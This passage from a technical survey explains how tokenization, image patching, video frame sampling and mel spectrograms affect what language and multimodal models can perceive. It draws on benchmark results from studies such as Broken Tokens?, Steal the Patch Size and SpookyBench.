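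Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Broken Tokens?* on 20 tests with three models trained to follow instructions. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. These percentages somewhat overstate the models' robustness, because guessing also earns points on multiple-choice tests. On one set of difficult science questions, OLMo-2's score fell from 77.0% to 32.4%. That is 42% of its original score, but only 7.4 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

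Splitting the text into single characters raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. For sums with ten-digit numbers, Zheng and colleagues instead grouped the digits in threes from the right. This raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, in line with what Singh and Strouse had found using commas. But with single characters, all three models did worse on a broader test of character skills, where Llama fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. That test also includes tasks about whole words and their meaning, which may explain part of the drop.

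Models that had only learned to continue text could not handle the split input. One began its answer to a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think that models interpret the split text as misspelled, so a model that continues text imitates the supposed mistakes, while a model trained to answer a user writes its reply normally. In their tests, models became able to handle split input during the first stage of training on instructions and responses.

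Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked at how models make sense of such input. At each character, they compared the model's internal vector with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. If T is the set of tokens that the normal tokenizer would have produced and P is the set of all these matches, the recovery score in a given layer is

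R = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

For instance, if "natural" is entered as seven separate letters and the token "natural" appears among the matches, that token counts as recovered. The best layer's score ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%, depending on the model and the test. The models had evidently reassembled many of the usual tokens.

Yang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the models need the recovered words. In the first, they removed the part of the internal vectors that pointed towards each recovered token. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started removing it in the early layers, but hardly at all when they started in the late layers. In the second, they stopped the letters of a word from attending to one another, which lowered both recovery and accuracy. This is good evidence that models use the recovered words to understand the text.

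However, the recovery score is a poor guide to how much accuracy different models lose. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 53.8% of the tokens and lost only 2.3 percentage points, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8. The score may miss words that a model stores in another form. Timing also seems to matter, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, and its accuracy depended on those.

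### Prompts that end inside a word

Subword tokens can also distort what a model writes next. Minixhofer and colleagues compare the texts "Hello Wor!" and "Hello World!". With a typical vocabulary, the first contains the token " Wor" and the second the token " World", so the tokenizer's cuts depend on later letters. If a prompt breaks off after "Hello Wor", the model receives the token " Wor", which was hardly ever followed by "ld" in its training data. The model is therefore unlikely to complete the word as "World", although the user may simply have stopped typing. This effect is known as tokenization bias. A space at the end of a prompt can cause the same problem, because the tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word after it.

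The remedy is to consider every token sequence that fits the text so far, including those whose last token extends beyond it. Let P(s) be the total probability of all sequences whose text begins with s. The probability that the next byte is b is then

P(b | s) = P(sb) / P(s).

Suppose that after "Hello", a model gives the token " World" a probability of 30%, " Words" 1.9% and " Wor" 0.1%, and no other token fits text that continues with " Wor". The three total 32%, so the letter after " Wor" is l with a probability of at least 30/32, or about 94%. An ordinary prompt that ends in " Wor" keeps only the 0.1% case.

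*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents exact and approximate algorithms for this conversion. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with a method that needs no further training. Both methods correct the probabilities, but the model still computes with subword tokens, so it gains no information about how words are spelled.

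Models that read bytes without grouping them don't have this bias. Bolmo may retain a little of it, because its boundaries depend on the next byte and so reveal one bit about that byte.

### Do leading models read bytes?

In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens. In October 2026, LMU Munich said that byte models were not yet a practical alternative, and that the model behind ChatGPT still split "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München". No leading developer is known to have switched since, although companies don't always disclose how their models process text.

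Developers also have less reason to switch to byte models than the popular examples suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' test, reasoning reduced the byte model's lead on English character tasks from 8.8 points to 1.8. A developer can get most of the benefit by letting a subword model write out the letters when it needs them, which avoids the extra computation on all other text. Models that work mainly with code or biological sequences may have more to gain, because single characters matter throughout their input.

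### What bytes leave out

Reading bytes nearly eliminates the problem of rarely trained vocabulary entries. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, and most of the others are common in large multilingual text collections. However, rare characters and names remain rare as byte sequences, so a model may have learned little about them. Bolmo's old embedding table may also contain poorly trained entries, although the byte vectors still identify the string.

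Bytes don't describe what a character looks like. The Latin letter a is byte 97, while the Cyrillic letter а, which looks the same in most fonts, is bytes 208 and 176. A model can easily tell them apart, but it has to learn from other text that they look alike to people. It has to learn the number of strokes in a Chinese character the same way.

Bytes don't encode sound either. The Chinese words for "he" (他) and "she" (她) are both pronounced tā, but their bytes are 228, 187, 150 and 229, 165, 185. English spelling gives more clues to pronunciation, and Pagnoni and colleagues report that their byte model outperformed a subword model on tasks involving it. But "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb are the same four bytes, so a model can distinguish them only by context.

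These gaps arise when someone stores writing or speech as text, before any tokenizer runs. A model can learn many general facts about shape and sound from dictionaries and other descriptions, as Qwen's original score of 98% on pronunciation shows. But the bytes don't record how a particular word looked on a page or how a particular person said it, so the model needs an image or a recording to learn that.

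## Images cut into patches and video cut into frames

A photograph can show how a word looked on the page, but it may have millions of pixels, and a vision-language model, which accepts images along with text, condenses them heavily before its language part receives them. This usually takes five steps:

1. Software shrinks the image if it has more pixels than the model accepts.
2. The software cuts the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide.
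3. A learned matrix turns the numbers in each patch into a vector.
4. A vision encoder, which is itself a transformer, compares the patches with one another and updates their vectors.
5. A small network converts the results into vectors that the language model can use, often merging several neighbours into one.

The Qwen models merge patches in groups of 2×2, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *GAP-MLLM*. Qwen3-VL uses 16×16-pixel patches, so each vector that reaches the language model represents 32×32 pixels.

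### How much detail can survive

Shrinking an image loses detail. In its hardest test, *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models images with about 17 times fewer pixels than the originals, or roughly a quarter of the width and height. A pixel usually has 24 bits, so a group of 17 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁸ possible values, while the one pixel that replaces them has only 2²⁴. A letter 12 pixels tall shrinks to 3 pixels, and different letters may become identical.

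Cutting the image into patches loses nothing, because the patches together contain every pixel. Whether the next step loses anything depends on the length of the vector. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a 16×16 patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model calculates

v = Wp + b,

where p is the list of 768 numbers, W is the learned matrix, b is a learned list of constants and v is the resulting vector. If v has at least 768 numbers, W can give every possible patch a different vector, and a program that knows W and b can then calculate every pixel from v. The only condition is that the columns of W are linearly independent, which means that no pattern of pixel changes cancels out.

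According to *EviViT* (2026), the vision encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 1,152 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Both have room for the whole patch. A patch 14 pixels wide is even smaller, at 588 numbers.

If v had only 384 numbers, W would cancel out at least 384 independent patterns of pixel changes. Because pixel values come in whole steps, two real patches that differ by such a pattern might still get slightly different vectors, but the rest of the network would have trouble using such a small difference. A long vector doesn't guarantee that a detail stays usable either, because training rewards good answers, not preserving pixels.

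Merging combines four patches, which together have 3,072 numbers, into one vector. If that vector has fewer numbers, the network can't distinguish all possible four-patch blocks, at least if we treat pixel values as continuous. Qwen3-VL's language model also receives three extra sets of vectors from inside the encoder, so the merged vector's length alone doesn't settle whether merging loses information in that model.

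### Counting the cells of a grid

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, found a simple task in which the cuts between patches affect a model's answers. They drew a square grid of six by six coloured cells and asked models for the size of the grid. Each cell had one of eight colours, chosen at random. They then varied the width of the cells, testing about 40 widths with 1,200 images each. In five of the models, accuracy dropped at regular intervals:

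| Model | Cell widths with low accuracy, in pixels | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | around 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

This happens because, at these widths, the borders between cells line up with the borders between patches. Qwen3-VL, for example, uses 16-pixel patches. If the cells of a grid are 40 pixels wide, the first border runs through the middle of the third patch, which then contains two colours. If the cells are 48 pixels wide, the first border falls between the third and fourth patches. All the other borders also fall between patches, so each patch has a single colour.

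The patch widths of the Qwen models are public and match the spacing of the dips. For Claude and GPT-4.1-mini, Hu and colleagues inferred the widths from the dips. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern with five-by-five and seven-by-seven grids, so the effect doesn't depend on one grid size. GPT-4o had no regular dips, and Hu and colleagues suspect that it resizes every image to a fixed size. Six cells would then end up the same width whatever their original width.

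Hu and colleagues describe the borders as "erased at tokenization" and compare the effect to the letters in "strawberry". The comparison is good, but it counts against the word "erased", because the tokens of "strawberry" determine its letters, just as the patches determine the grid. If one patch is red and the next is blue, there is a border between them, and a program given the colours and positions of the patches can redraw the whole image exactly.

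Comparing tokens leads to the same conclusion. An image 192 pixels wide could show six by six cells of 32 pixels or twelve by twelve cells of 16 pixels. With 16-pixel patches, both images have 144 patches of a single colour each. Their tokens match only if the four small cells in every 2×2 block have the same colour, which would make the images themselves identical. If each small cell's colour is chosen at random from eight, the probability of this is 1 in 8¹⁰⁸. The tokens therefore preserve the size of the grid, but the model doesn't use that information.

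Borders between patches are probably harder to read because later layers have to detect them by comparing the patches' vectors, whereas the matrix W can detect a border inside a patch directly by subtracting one half of the patch from the other. This resembles the earlier example of two tokens that are each +1 or −1, where a linear classifier can't tell whether they agree. A transformer can learn such comparisons, but edges in ordinary photographs rarely line up with every patch border at once, so training gives it little reason to rely on those comparisons alone.

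The dips at 48 and 80 pixels in Qwen3-VL also suggest that the difficulty begins with the patches, not with merging. Merged blocks are 32 pixels wide, so at these cell widths some borders run through the middle of a block. The merged vector then contains information from both colours, but accuracy was still low. Hu and colleagues did not use probes, so it is unclear whether the encoder fails to detect the borders or the language model fails to use them.

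The distinction isn't lost, so a small change should make the image readable. Making each cell a few pixels wider restored accuracy in the experiment. The risk is greatest for images with a regular structure, such as tables, pixel art and screenshots, though Hu and colleagues tested only coloured grids. All the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may compare patches better.

### What zooming in adds

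When a model gets a small detail in an image wrong, it often answers correctly after someone crops that part and enlarges it. Zooming in removes the background and spreads the same part of the image over more tokens. Either change may explain the improvement, so it doesn't prove that shrinking the image had removed the detail.

Ge and colleagues separated these effects. They gave three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3) images with about 17 times fewer pixels than the originals. They collected 567 cases in which a model first answered wrongly and then correctly after zooming into the original. The questions came from two sets: V\*, which asks about the attributes and positions of small objects, and ZoomBench. For each case, Ge and colleagues kept the first look at the image fixed and tried several kinds of second look, from cheapest to most expensive:

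- They gave the language model the vectors that it had already received for the region, without encoding anything again.
- They isolated the region, either by masking the background or by encoding a crop of the shrunken image at the same size.
- They enlarged the region from the shrunken image, which adds tokens but no information.
- They cropped the region from the original image, which adds pixels that the model had not received.

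They assigned each case to the least resource-intensive method that corrected the answer. As a control, they applied the same method to a random region of equal size, and they counted a correction only if the control did not also correct the answer. The last column of the table combines the results for the two sets.

| Cheapest second look that worked | V\* (196 cases) | ZoomBench (371 cases) | All 567 cases |
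|---|---|---|---|
| Existing vectors | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| Isolated region | 21% | 15% | 17% |
| Same pixels, enlarged | 42% | 32% | 35% |
| New pixels | 23% | 41% | 35% |

So shrinking the image explains at most about a third of these failures. In the other two thirds, the pixels the model received were sufficient. In one example, a purple object was still visibly purple in the shrunken image, but Qwen2.5-VL named the colour correctly only after Ge and colleagues enlarged the same pixels eightfold in each direction. In V\*, the relevant region typically took up four of Qwen2.5-VL's tokens before it was enlarged and 256 afterwards.

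The share of failures that needed new pixels may be even lower than a third. The main test enlarged each region by an amount that depended on its size, and a second test tried a range of magnifications. For objects, enlarging the same pixels kept helping up to 6 to 12 times their original width and height. If a case counts as solvable when any magnification worked, between 68% and 94% of the failures needed no new pixels, depending on the model and question set.

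The remaining details may have reached the language model and gone unused, or the encoder or the merging step may have dropped them first. Enlarging a shrunken image can't add information about the original, so if it corrects the answer, the detail was in the pixels that the encoder received, but it may not have reached the language model. Only the 12% of cases in the first row show directly that the language model already had the information it needed.

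The results also depend on how much the software shrinks the image. When Ge and colleagues reduced the number of pixels by a factor of 4 instead of 17, the share of failures that needed new pixels fell from 23% to 12% in V\* and from 41% to 23% in ZoomBench. Part of this drop could come from the two tests having different failures, but the share fell even more among 304 cases that appeared in both, from 45% to 16%. Text is more sensitive to shrinking than objects are. In a third set of questions, about text in photographs, half of the failures needed new pixels at the strongest reduction, and enlarging the same pixels more than fourfold gave no further improvement.

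These figures cover only failures that zooming corrects, and Ge and colleagues chose the region to zoom in on. When the models had to find it themselves in the most shrunken images, their boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. In practice, finding the right region may therefore be a bigger problem than reading its contents.

EviViT addresses this problem by adding a small component that uses the question to predict which parts of the image matter. It picks one or two regions that may contain the answer and one that provides context, encodes them again from the original image, and combines them with the view of the whole scene. The language model then answers in one step. To train the component, the developers recorded 1,144 searches in which people moved a cursor and zoomed to find an answer. The vision encoder and the language model stayed unchanged.

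EviViT raised average accuracy on fine details in all nine models tested, by 2.0 to 7.4 percentage points. Limited to about 4,000 image tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B with EviViT scored 68.9% on two sets of questions and used 3,620 tokens on average. Without EviViT, the model needed 13,310 tokens to reach 68.3%.

When both methods used the same number of tokens, reading the regions again from the original image was only 1.48 points more accurate than cropping them from the resized one, which fits Ge and colleagues' results. The two methods combined the views differently, so the effect of the new pixels alone could be somewhat smaller or larger. But most of EviViT's advantage seems to come from using more tokens for the right part of the image.

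### Shapes without names

A model can also overlook a large, sharp detail that it has no word for. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by marking an item in one image and asking which of four items in a second image matched it. Some items had familiar names, such as a star, a celebrity's face or a bicycle pedal. Others did not, such as a random closed curve, the face of a person who doesn't exist or the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame.

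They compared the models' answers with a simple calculation that picked whichever of the four candidates had vectors inside the model most similar to those of the marked item. Unlike an ordinary probe, this calculation requires no training, so it can't learn the task itself. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Items to match | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Comparing internal vectors |
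|---|---|---|---|
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random shapes | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Known faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Named points on objects | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points on objects | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |

The unnamed items were harder even for the vector comparison, so part of the difference has nothing to do with words. But for random shapes, the comparison was 29 percentage points more accurate than the model's best answers, so the model's vectors contained much of the information it needed but did not use. The comparison's accuracy is slightly inflated because it used the best layer for each task instead of one chosen in advance.

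Reasoning helped with points that have names, because the model could name the point in both images and match the words, but it lowered accuracy by 19 points with random shapes. Shahgir and colleagues found that the models made up descriptions of the shapes and then relied on them, though no short description captures a random curve. In the letter tasks, writing out the letters usually helped because a word has an exact spelling.

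To test whether names make the difference, Shahgir and colleagues taught models invented names for unfamiliar shapes. This closed much of the gap, though the improvement may not come from the names alone, because learning a name also gives a model more experience with the shape. Training models directly on the matching task worked even better, and those models relied less on words. Both methods improved the models without changing how they cut up images.

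### Events between frames

Most systems treat a video as a series of still images and use only some of them. A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, far more than a model can process at full detail. *PerceptionComp* (2026), a test of reasoning about videos, gave 64 evenly spaced frames to models that don't accept video directly, and only 50 to some GPT models. *TimeBlind* (2026) gave GPT-5 one frame per second in its control tests.

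With 64 frames from a ten-minute video, the gap between frames is about 9.4 seconds. If an event lasts d seconds and happens at a random time, and the frames are s seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

d/s,

or 1 if the event lasts longer than the gap. Someone who takes two seconds to slip a phone into a bag has a 21% chance of appearing in a frame while doing it. If none of the frames shows the event or its effects, a video with the theft and one without it produce the same tokens, so the distinction is lost. Regular events can also be misleading: at one frame per second, a lamp that blinks once a second looks permanently on or permanently off.

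A model can often infer an event that happened between frames from the traces it left. If a cup stands on a table in one frame and lies in pieces on the floor in the next, it evidently fell. But the model can't see whether someone pushed it. To find out, it needs more frames from those few seconds, which a system can provide without adding frames from the rest of the video.

### Order and direction

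Even when the right frames reach the model, it may not use their order. Researchers often test this by shuffling the frames, which keeps every image but loses the sequence. *Watch, Don't Glance*, a November 2026 benchmark, gave models 16 frames per clip, either in order or shuffled. Shuffling lowered the score of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 10.6 points and that of Gemma-4-31B by 10.1, so both models use the order to some extent. The smaller Gemma-4-12B lost only 1.5 points, but its score was already low at 15.4, which left little room for a drop.

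Training can increase a model's sensitivity to time. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model for this purpose and tested it on paired questions designed to be unanswerable from a single image. The model scored 58.1% with the full video and 13.2% with shuffled frames, about the same as the 13.3% expected from guessing.

Models are still much better at noticing strange objects than strange sequences. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object or a changed colour, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as a reversed action. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 56.2% of spatial anomalies, compared with 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but both detected fewer than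 3% of temporal ones. The models often described reversed or shuffled videos as if the events were in their normal order.

The direction of a moving object is one of the clearest examples of a detail that models miss in video. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed models a single simple shape moving left, right, up or down across a plain background. LLaVA-Video-7B chose the right direction from four options only 27.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 53.5%.

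Lee and colleagues then used linear probes to test whether the direction could be recovered at different stages of LLaVA-Video. The probes recovered it 99.8% of the time from the vision encoder's output, and 96.5% of the time after the network that adapts this output for the language model. At the position where the language model produces its answer, they still averaged about 95% across layers. The start and end positions varied at random, and the test videos used paths that weren't in the probes' training data, so the probes couldn't rely on where the shape was. The direction was still present in the model when it answered, but the model failed to connect it to the right option.

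Training data may be one reason. Lee and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of the examples in one large video dataset depend on direction. When they trained the model further on 100,000 simple synthetic videos, its accuracy on new videos of the same kind rose to 99.7%. It did less well with realistic objects and backgrounds, where its answers were 12 points less accurate than the probe. Also training the model to predict how far the object had moved between frames reduced this gap. This helped with real videos too, although the training included none. The finished model received the same kind of input as before.

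### Shapes made of moving noise

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which only motion carries information. Each frame looks like random black and white speckles. In most of the videos, the speckles inside a hidden word or object move in one direction while those around it move in the opposite direction. People see the shape while the video plays, but it disappears when they pause it. A smaller group of videos hides moving scenes, with speckles that move in the brighter parts of the scene and stay still elsewhere.

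Six people identified about 98% of the hidden content. More than 25 models scored 0%, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asking them to reason step by step made no difference. Some Qwen models answered "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video showed. As of June 2026, the score table on the project's website, also titled *Time Blindness* (2026), still showed 0% for every model. But its newest entries, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, date from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

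Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture is at fault because it extracts features from each frame before combining them over time. None of their three main pieces of evidence fully settles the matter.

The first is a test of frame rates. People identified 95.6% of the content at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and nothing at 1. Four models scored 0% at every rate, so more frames alone don't solve the problem. Because people also fail at one frame per second, a score of 0% from a system that samples at that rate is weak evidence about its model.

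The second is that training didn't help. Two models still scored 0% after training on up to 1,100 such videos, though this is far fewer than the 100,000 videos that Lee and colleagues used for the much easier task of recognizing direction. Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two vision models, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, just to detect whether a video contained a hidden shape, and both performed close to chance. V-JEPA 2's failure is stronger evidence because it processes frames together, while DINOv3 processed them separately and averaged the results, which makes it hard to detect any motion.

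However, preprocessing may have contributed to that failure. The videos are 960×540 pixels, and the speckles are one to three pixels wide. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Time Blindness* (2026), the two vision models received clips of 256×256 pixels. If the software shrank the frames to this size instead of cropping them, each new pixel would have replaced about eight original ones, blending the smallest speckles into shades of grey. Much of the motion could then have been lost before either model received the clip. Vision-language models that shrink video frames to save tokens may lose motion in the same way.

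Upadhyay and colleagues also used a standard algorithm to calculate the motion between frames and drew the outlines of the moving regions onto the video. Qwen2-VL-7B then identified 51.5% of the content and GPT-4o identified 59.1%, although both still failed on almost all the moving scenes. The hidden words and objects can therefore be recovered from the original video, and the models can recognize many of them once a single frame shows their outlines.

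This test can't show whether the motion was still present in the frames the models received, because the algorithm worked on the original frames. The successful probes in Lee and colleagues' experiment rule out such a loss for a large moving shape, but fine speckles are much easier to destroy. A better test would run the motion algorithm on the frames that remain after sampling and resizing, much as Ge and colleagues reconstructed the exact image each model had received. If the algorithm still found the hidden shapes, the models would be missing shapes that were present in their input. If it didn't, the models might need larger or more frequent frames before any change to their architecture could help.

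## Sound bins modelled on human hearing

Sampling too rarely can hide changes in a sound, just as it can hide a blinking lamp in a video. A recorder measures the signal from a microphone thousands of times per second, and these measurements can only represent frequencies below half the sampling rate. At 16,000 samples per second, for example, a tone at 10,000 hertz can produce the same numbers as a tone at 6,000 hertz. To prevent this, recorders and resampling software use the filter mentioned earlier to remove everything above the limit, here 8,000 hertz.

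According to *Beyond the Baseband* (2026), a paper about animal calls, pretrained audio models typically work at 16,000 samples per second. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper does too, so it receives no sound above 8,000 hertz, even if the microphone recorded it.

### From sound wave to mel bins

Ten seconds of sound at this rate contain 160,000 samples, too many for most models to process one by one. Software therefore usually turns the recording into a mel spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each range of frequencies is at each moment. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, describe the usual steps:

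1. The software cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows of 10 to 30 milliseconds.
2. A Fourier transform splits each window into pure tones and gives the strength and phase of each one. The phase is the point in its cycle at which a tone starts.
3. The software keeps the strengths and drops the phases.
4. It adds up the strengths of neighbouring frequencies in overlapping bins.
5. It often takes the logarithm of each sum, because people judge loudness more by ratios than by differences.

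The first Whisper models divide sound into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. Each window has 400 samples, from which the Fourier transform calculates the strengths of 201 frequencies, 40 hertz apart. The models then combine these into 80 bins, with one number for each bin. One second of sound takes up 100 positions instead of 16,000.

The bins follow the mel scale, which describes how high a tone sounds to listeners. Necciari, Holighaus and colleagues (2016), in *A Perceptually Motivated Filter Bank with Perfect Reconstruction for Audio Signal Processing*, give a popular formula for it:

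mel = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700),

where f is the frequency in hertz. A tone at 1,000 hertz has a pitch of about 1,000 mel, but one at 8,000 hertz has only 2,840. If 80 bins divide this range evenly, their centres are about 35 mel apart. Going from 200 to 300 hertz covers 119 mel, or more than three bins. Going from 7,000 to 7,100 hertz covers only 15 mel, less than half a bin. In hertz, the distance between neighbouring centres is roughly

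0.031 × (700 + f),

which is 28 hertz near 200 hertz and 240 hertz near 7,000 hertz. Some software uses a slightly different version of the scale, so the exact distances vary. At the low end, the bins are also finer than the sound reaching them, because a 25-millisecond window can only separate tones that are about 40 hertz apart.

### What a speech recognizer never receives

A speech recognizer like Whisper doesn't receive frequencies above 8,000 hertz or the phases of the tones in a recording. Swapping the two wires of a microphone turns every sample into its negative, which changes the phase of every tone but not its strength. The original and inverted recordings therefore produce identical spectrograms, so the recognizer can't tell them apart, and people rarely can either.

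Phase also carries the timing of events within a window. A click near the start of a window contains the same frequencies as a click near its end and differs from it mainly in phase. Overlapping windows restore some of this timing, because a click appears strongly in one window and weakly in the next.

The bins remove further detail. Suppose two neighbouring bins are centred at 6,880 and 7,120 hertz. A single tone at 7,000 hertz lies halfway between them and contributes half its power to each. Two tones at 6,880 and 7,120 hertz, each with half the power of the single tone, fill the two bins to almost the same level. The model can hardly tell one tone from two, although the full list of 201 strengths would show the difference clearly.

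Spacing the bins like human hearing doesn't by itself cause this loss. Necciari and colleagues built filters spaced this way that still let software reconstruct the original sound perfectly. Their filters keep the detailed output of each frequency band, using at least 1.1 numbers for every sample of the recording. A mel spectrogram keeps only the total strength in each bin, which with Whisper's settings comes to one number for every two samples.

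### Why these bins suit speech

The human ear merges neighbouring frequencies too. In a standard model of hearing, it works like a row of filters whose width in hertz, by a formula that Necciari and colleagues quote, is

24.7 + f/9.265.

The ear's filters are about 46 hertz wide at 200 hertz and 780 hertz wide at 7,000 hertz. The centres of the 80 mel bins are closer together than this at both frequencies, so the bins separate tones at least as finely as the ear's filters do. This comparison leaves out timing, which the ear can follow more closely than a 25-millisecond window allows.

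People produce speech for other people to hear, and much of it lies well below 8,000 hertz. Some speaker recognition tests use telephone recordings with 8,000 samples per second, which contain nothing above 4,000 hertz. The missing phases and high frequencies probably matter little for transcribing speech, though they may matter more for detecting synthetic speech.

Fixed bins can make a sound easier for a network to use. McLoughlin and colleagues cite a test on bird calls in which a network given mel spectrograms correctly identified 77% of the recordings, while one given the raw samples identified 71%. The raw samples contain all the information in the spectrogram and more, so the second network failed to use some of what it received. But the two networks had different designs, which may explain part of the gap.

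Bins that fit the task can still work better than a general rule. In experiments that McLoughlin and colleagues summarize, one system merged frequencies in groups of equal size, and the other used groups chosen to spread the differences between the sounds evenly among them. With noise as strong as the sounds, the first system recognized 75.1% of everyday sounds and the second 84.0%. With little noise, the scores were 94.8% and 96.3%. McLoughlin and colleagues add that the design of the network matters more than the choice of groups.

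### Insect songs

Crickets, grasshoppers and cicadas are a harder test for mel bins because they make most of their sound at high frequencies, where the bins are widest. *Adaptive Representations of Sound for Automatic Insect Recognition* (Faiß, 2022) compared mel bins with LEAF, a filterbank that learns the position and width of its bins during training. The data were 335 recordings of 32 species, totalling 57 minutes. Both systems had 64 bins up to 22,050 hertz, and LEAF's bins started at nearly the same positions as the mel bins.

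The mel formula places the centres of 16 of the 64 bins below 1,000 hertz, where these recordings contain very little insect sound. It places only six between 7,000 and 10,000 hertz, where the cicadas of the genus *Platypleura* are loudest. Fourteen of the 32 species belong to this genus, and their songs sound much alike.

Faiß and Stowell (2023) repeated the comparison with more data for the published version, which has the same title. The table gives median accuracy over five runs for the smallest set and three runs for the others. The last two columns show single runs of a slightly larger network, with five layers instead of four.

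| Species | Recordings | Mel bins | LEAF | Mel bins, larger network | LEAF, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 335 | 62% | 76% | – | – |
| 47 | 1,006 | 77% | 81% | 85% | 86% |
| 66 | 1,554 | 78% | 80% | 82% | 83% |

LEAF was clearly better on the smallest set, but its five runs ranged from 59% to 78%, and the test set had only 74 recordings. On the larger sets, its advantage shrank to a few points, and to one point with the larger network. For 47 species, adding a layer to the network raised accuracy by about eight points with the same mel bins as input, so the bins had evidently preserved details that the smaller network didn't use.

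To find out which part of LEAF helped, Faiß and Stowell let only some of its settings change during training. When LEAF could adjust its bins but not its loudness compression, it did about as well as the full version. When it could adjust only the compression, training became unstable and accuracy on 47 species fell to 71%. This suggests the advantage came from adjusting the bins.

However, the trained bins still covered the frequency range much as the mel scale does. Some moved by several thousand hertz, and the highest dropped from 22,050 to about 13,000 hertz, but the bins did not generally shift towards high frequencies. If mel spacing were badly wrong for insects, one might expect training to change it more. Faiß and Stowell suggest that training may have found a solution near the bins' starting point, and that other starting points should be tested.

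Later work with mel bins also makes a serious loss unlikely, at least for these species. Faiß, Ghani and Stowell (2025), in *InsectSet459*, reached 97.7% accuracy on the same 66 species with 128 mel bins. Their network had about 20 million parameters, compared with about 28,000 in the earlier study. They had tuned it on this dataset, so the figure may be somewhat too high. The network may also have used other clues, such as background noise typical of one person's recordings. But such a high score would be very hard to explain if the bins had erased the differences between many of the songs.

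The new dataset is harder, with 26,399 recordings of 459 species. The same type of network correctly identified 72.2% of the test recordings. About half of the species have fewer than 25 recordings, and accuracy was lowest for the rare ones, so a lack of examples probably explains much of the drop in accuracy.

### Calls above the limit

The sampling rate is a bigger problem than the bins for animals that call above the range of human hearing. Faiß cites an estimate that 66% of katydid (bush cricket) species produce sound above 20,000 hertz, and some insects reach 150,000. If two species call only above 8,000 hertz and the recordings are otherwise alike, a model that works at 16,000 samples per second receives the same input for both.

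Faiß and colleagues kept the original sampling rates in their dataset, which run from 8,000 to 500,000 samples per second, but both networks they tested used a lower, fixed rate. One received frequencies up to 22,000 hertz and the other up to 16,000. They suspect that these limits explain the poor results for some species. The two networks got nearly the same average score when every species counted equally, so the range between 16,000 and 22,000 hertz may add little for most species. However, the networks also differ in other ways, and the test didn't cover frequencies above 22,000 hertz.

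Raising the sampling rate while keeping the mel scale would solve only part of the problem. If 64 mel bins covered frequencies up to 150,000 hertz, neighbouring centres near 100,000 hertz would be about 8,300 hertz apart, more than the whole range that Whisper receives. McLoughlin and colleagues call the mel scale inappropriate for ultrasound and note that studies of bat calls often use evenly spaced frequencies. Some systems that detect machine faults from sound reverse the mel scale, with narrow bins at high frequencies and wide ones at low frequencies.

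Training a large model at a high sampling rate takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the Baseband* therefore splits a recording into several frequency bands, converts each one for an existing model that takes 16,000 samples per second, and combines the results. *Rate-Agnostic Bioacoustics* (2026) proposes a model that accepts recordings at their original rates, which in fieldwork range from 300 to more than 250,000 samples per second.

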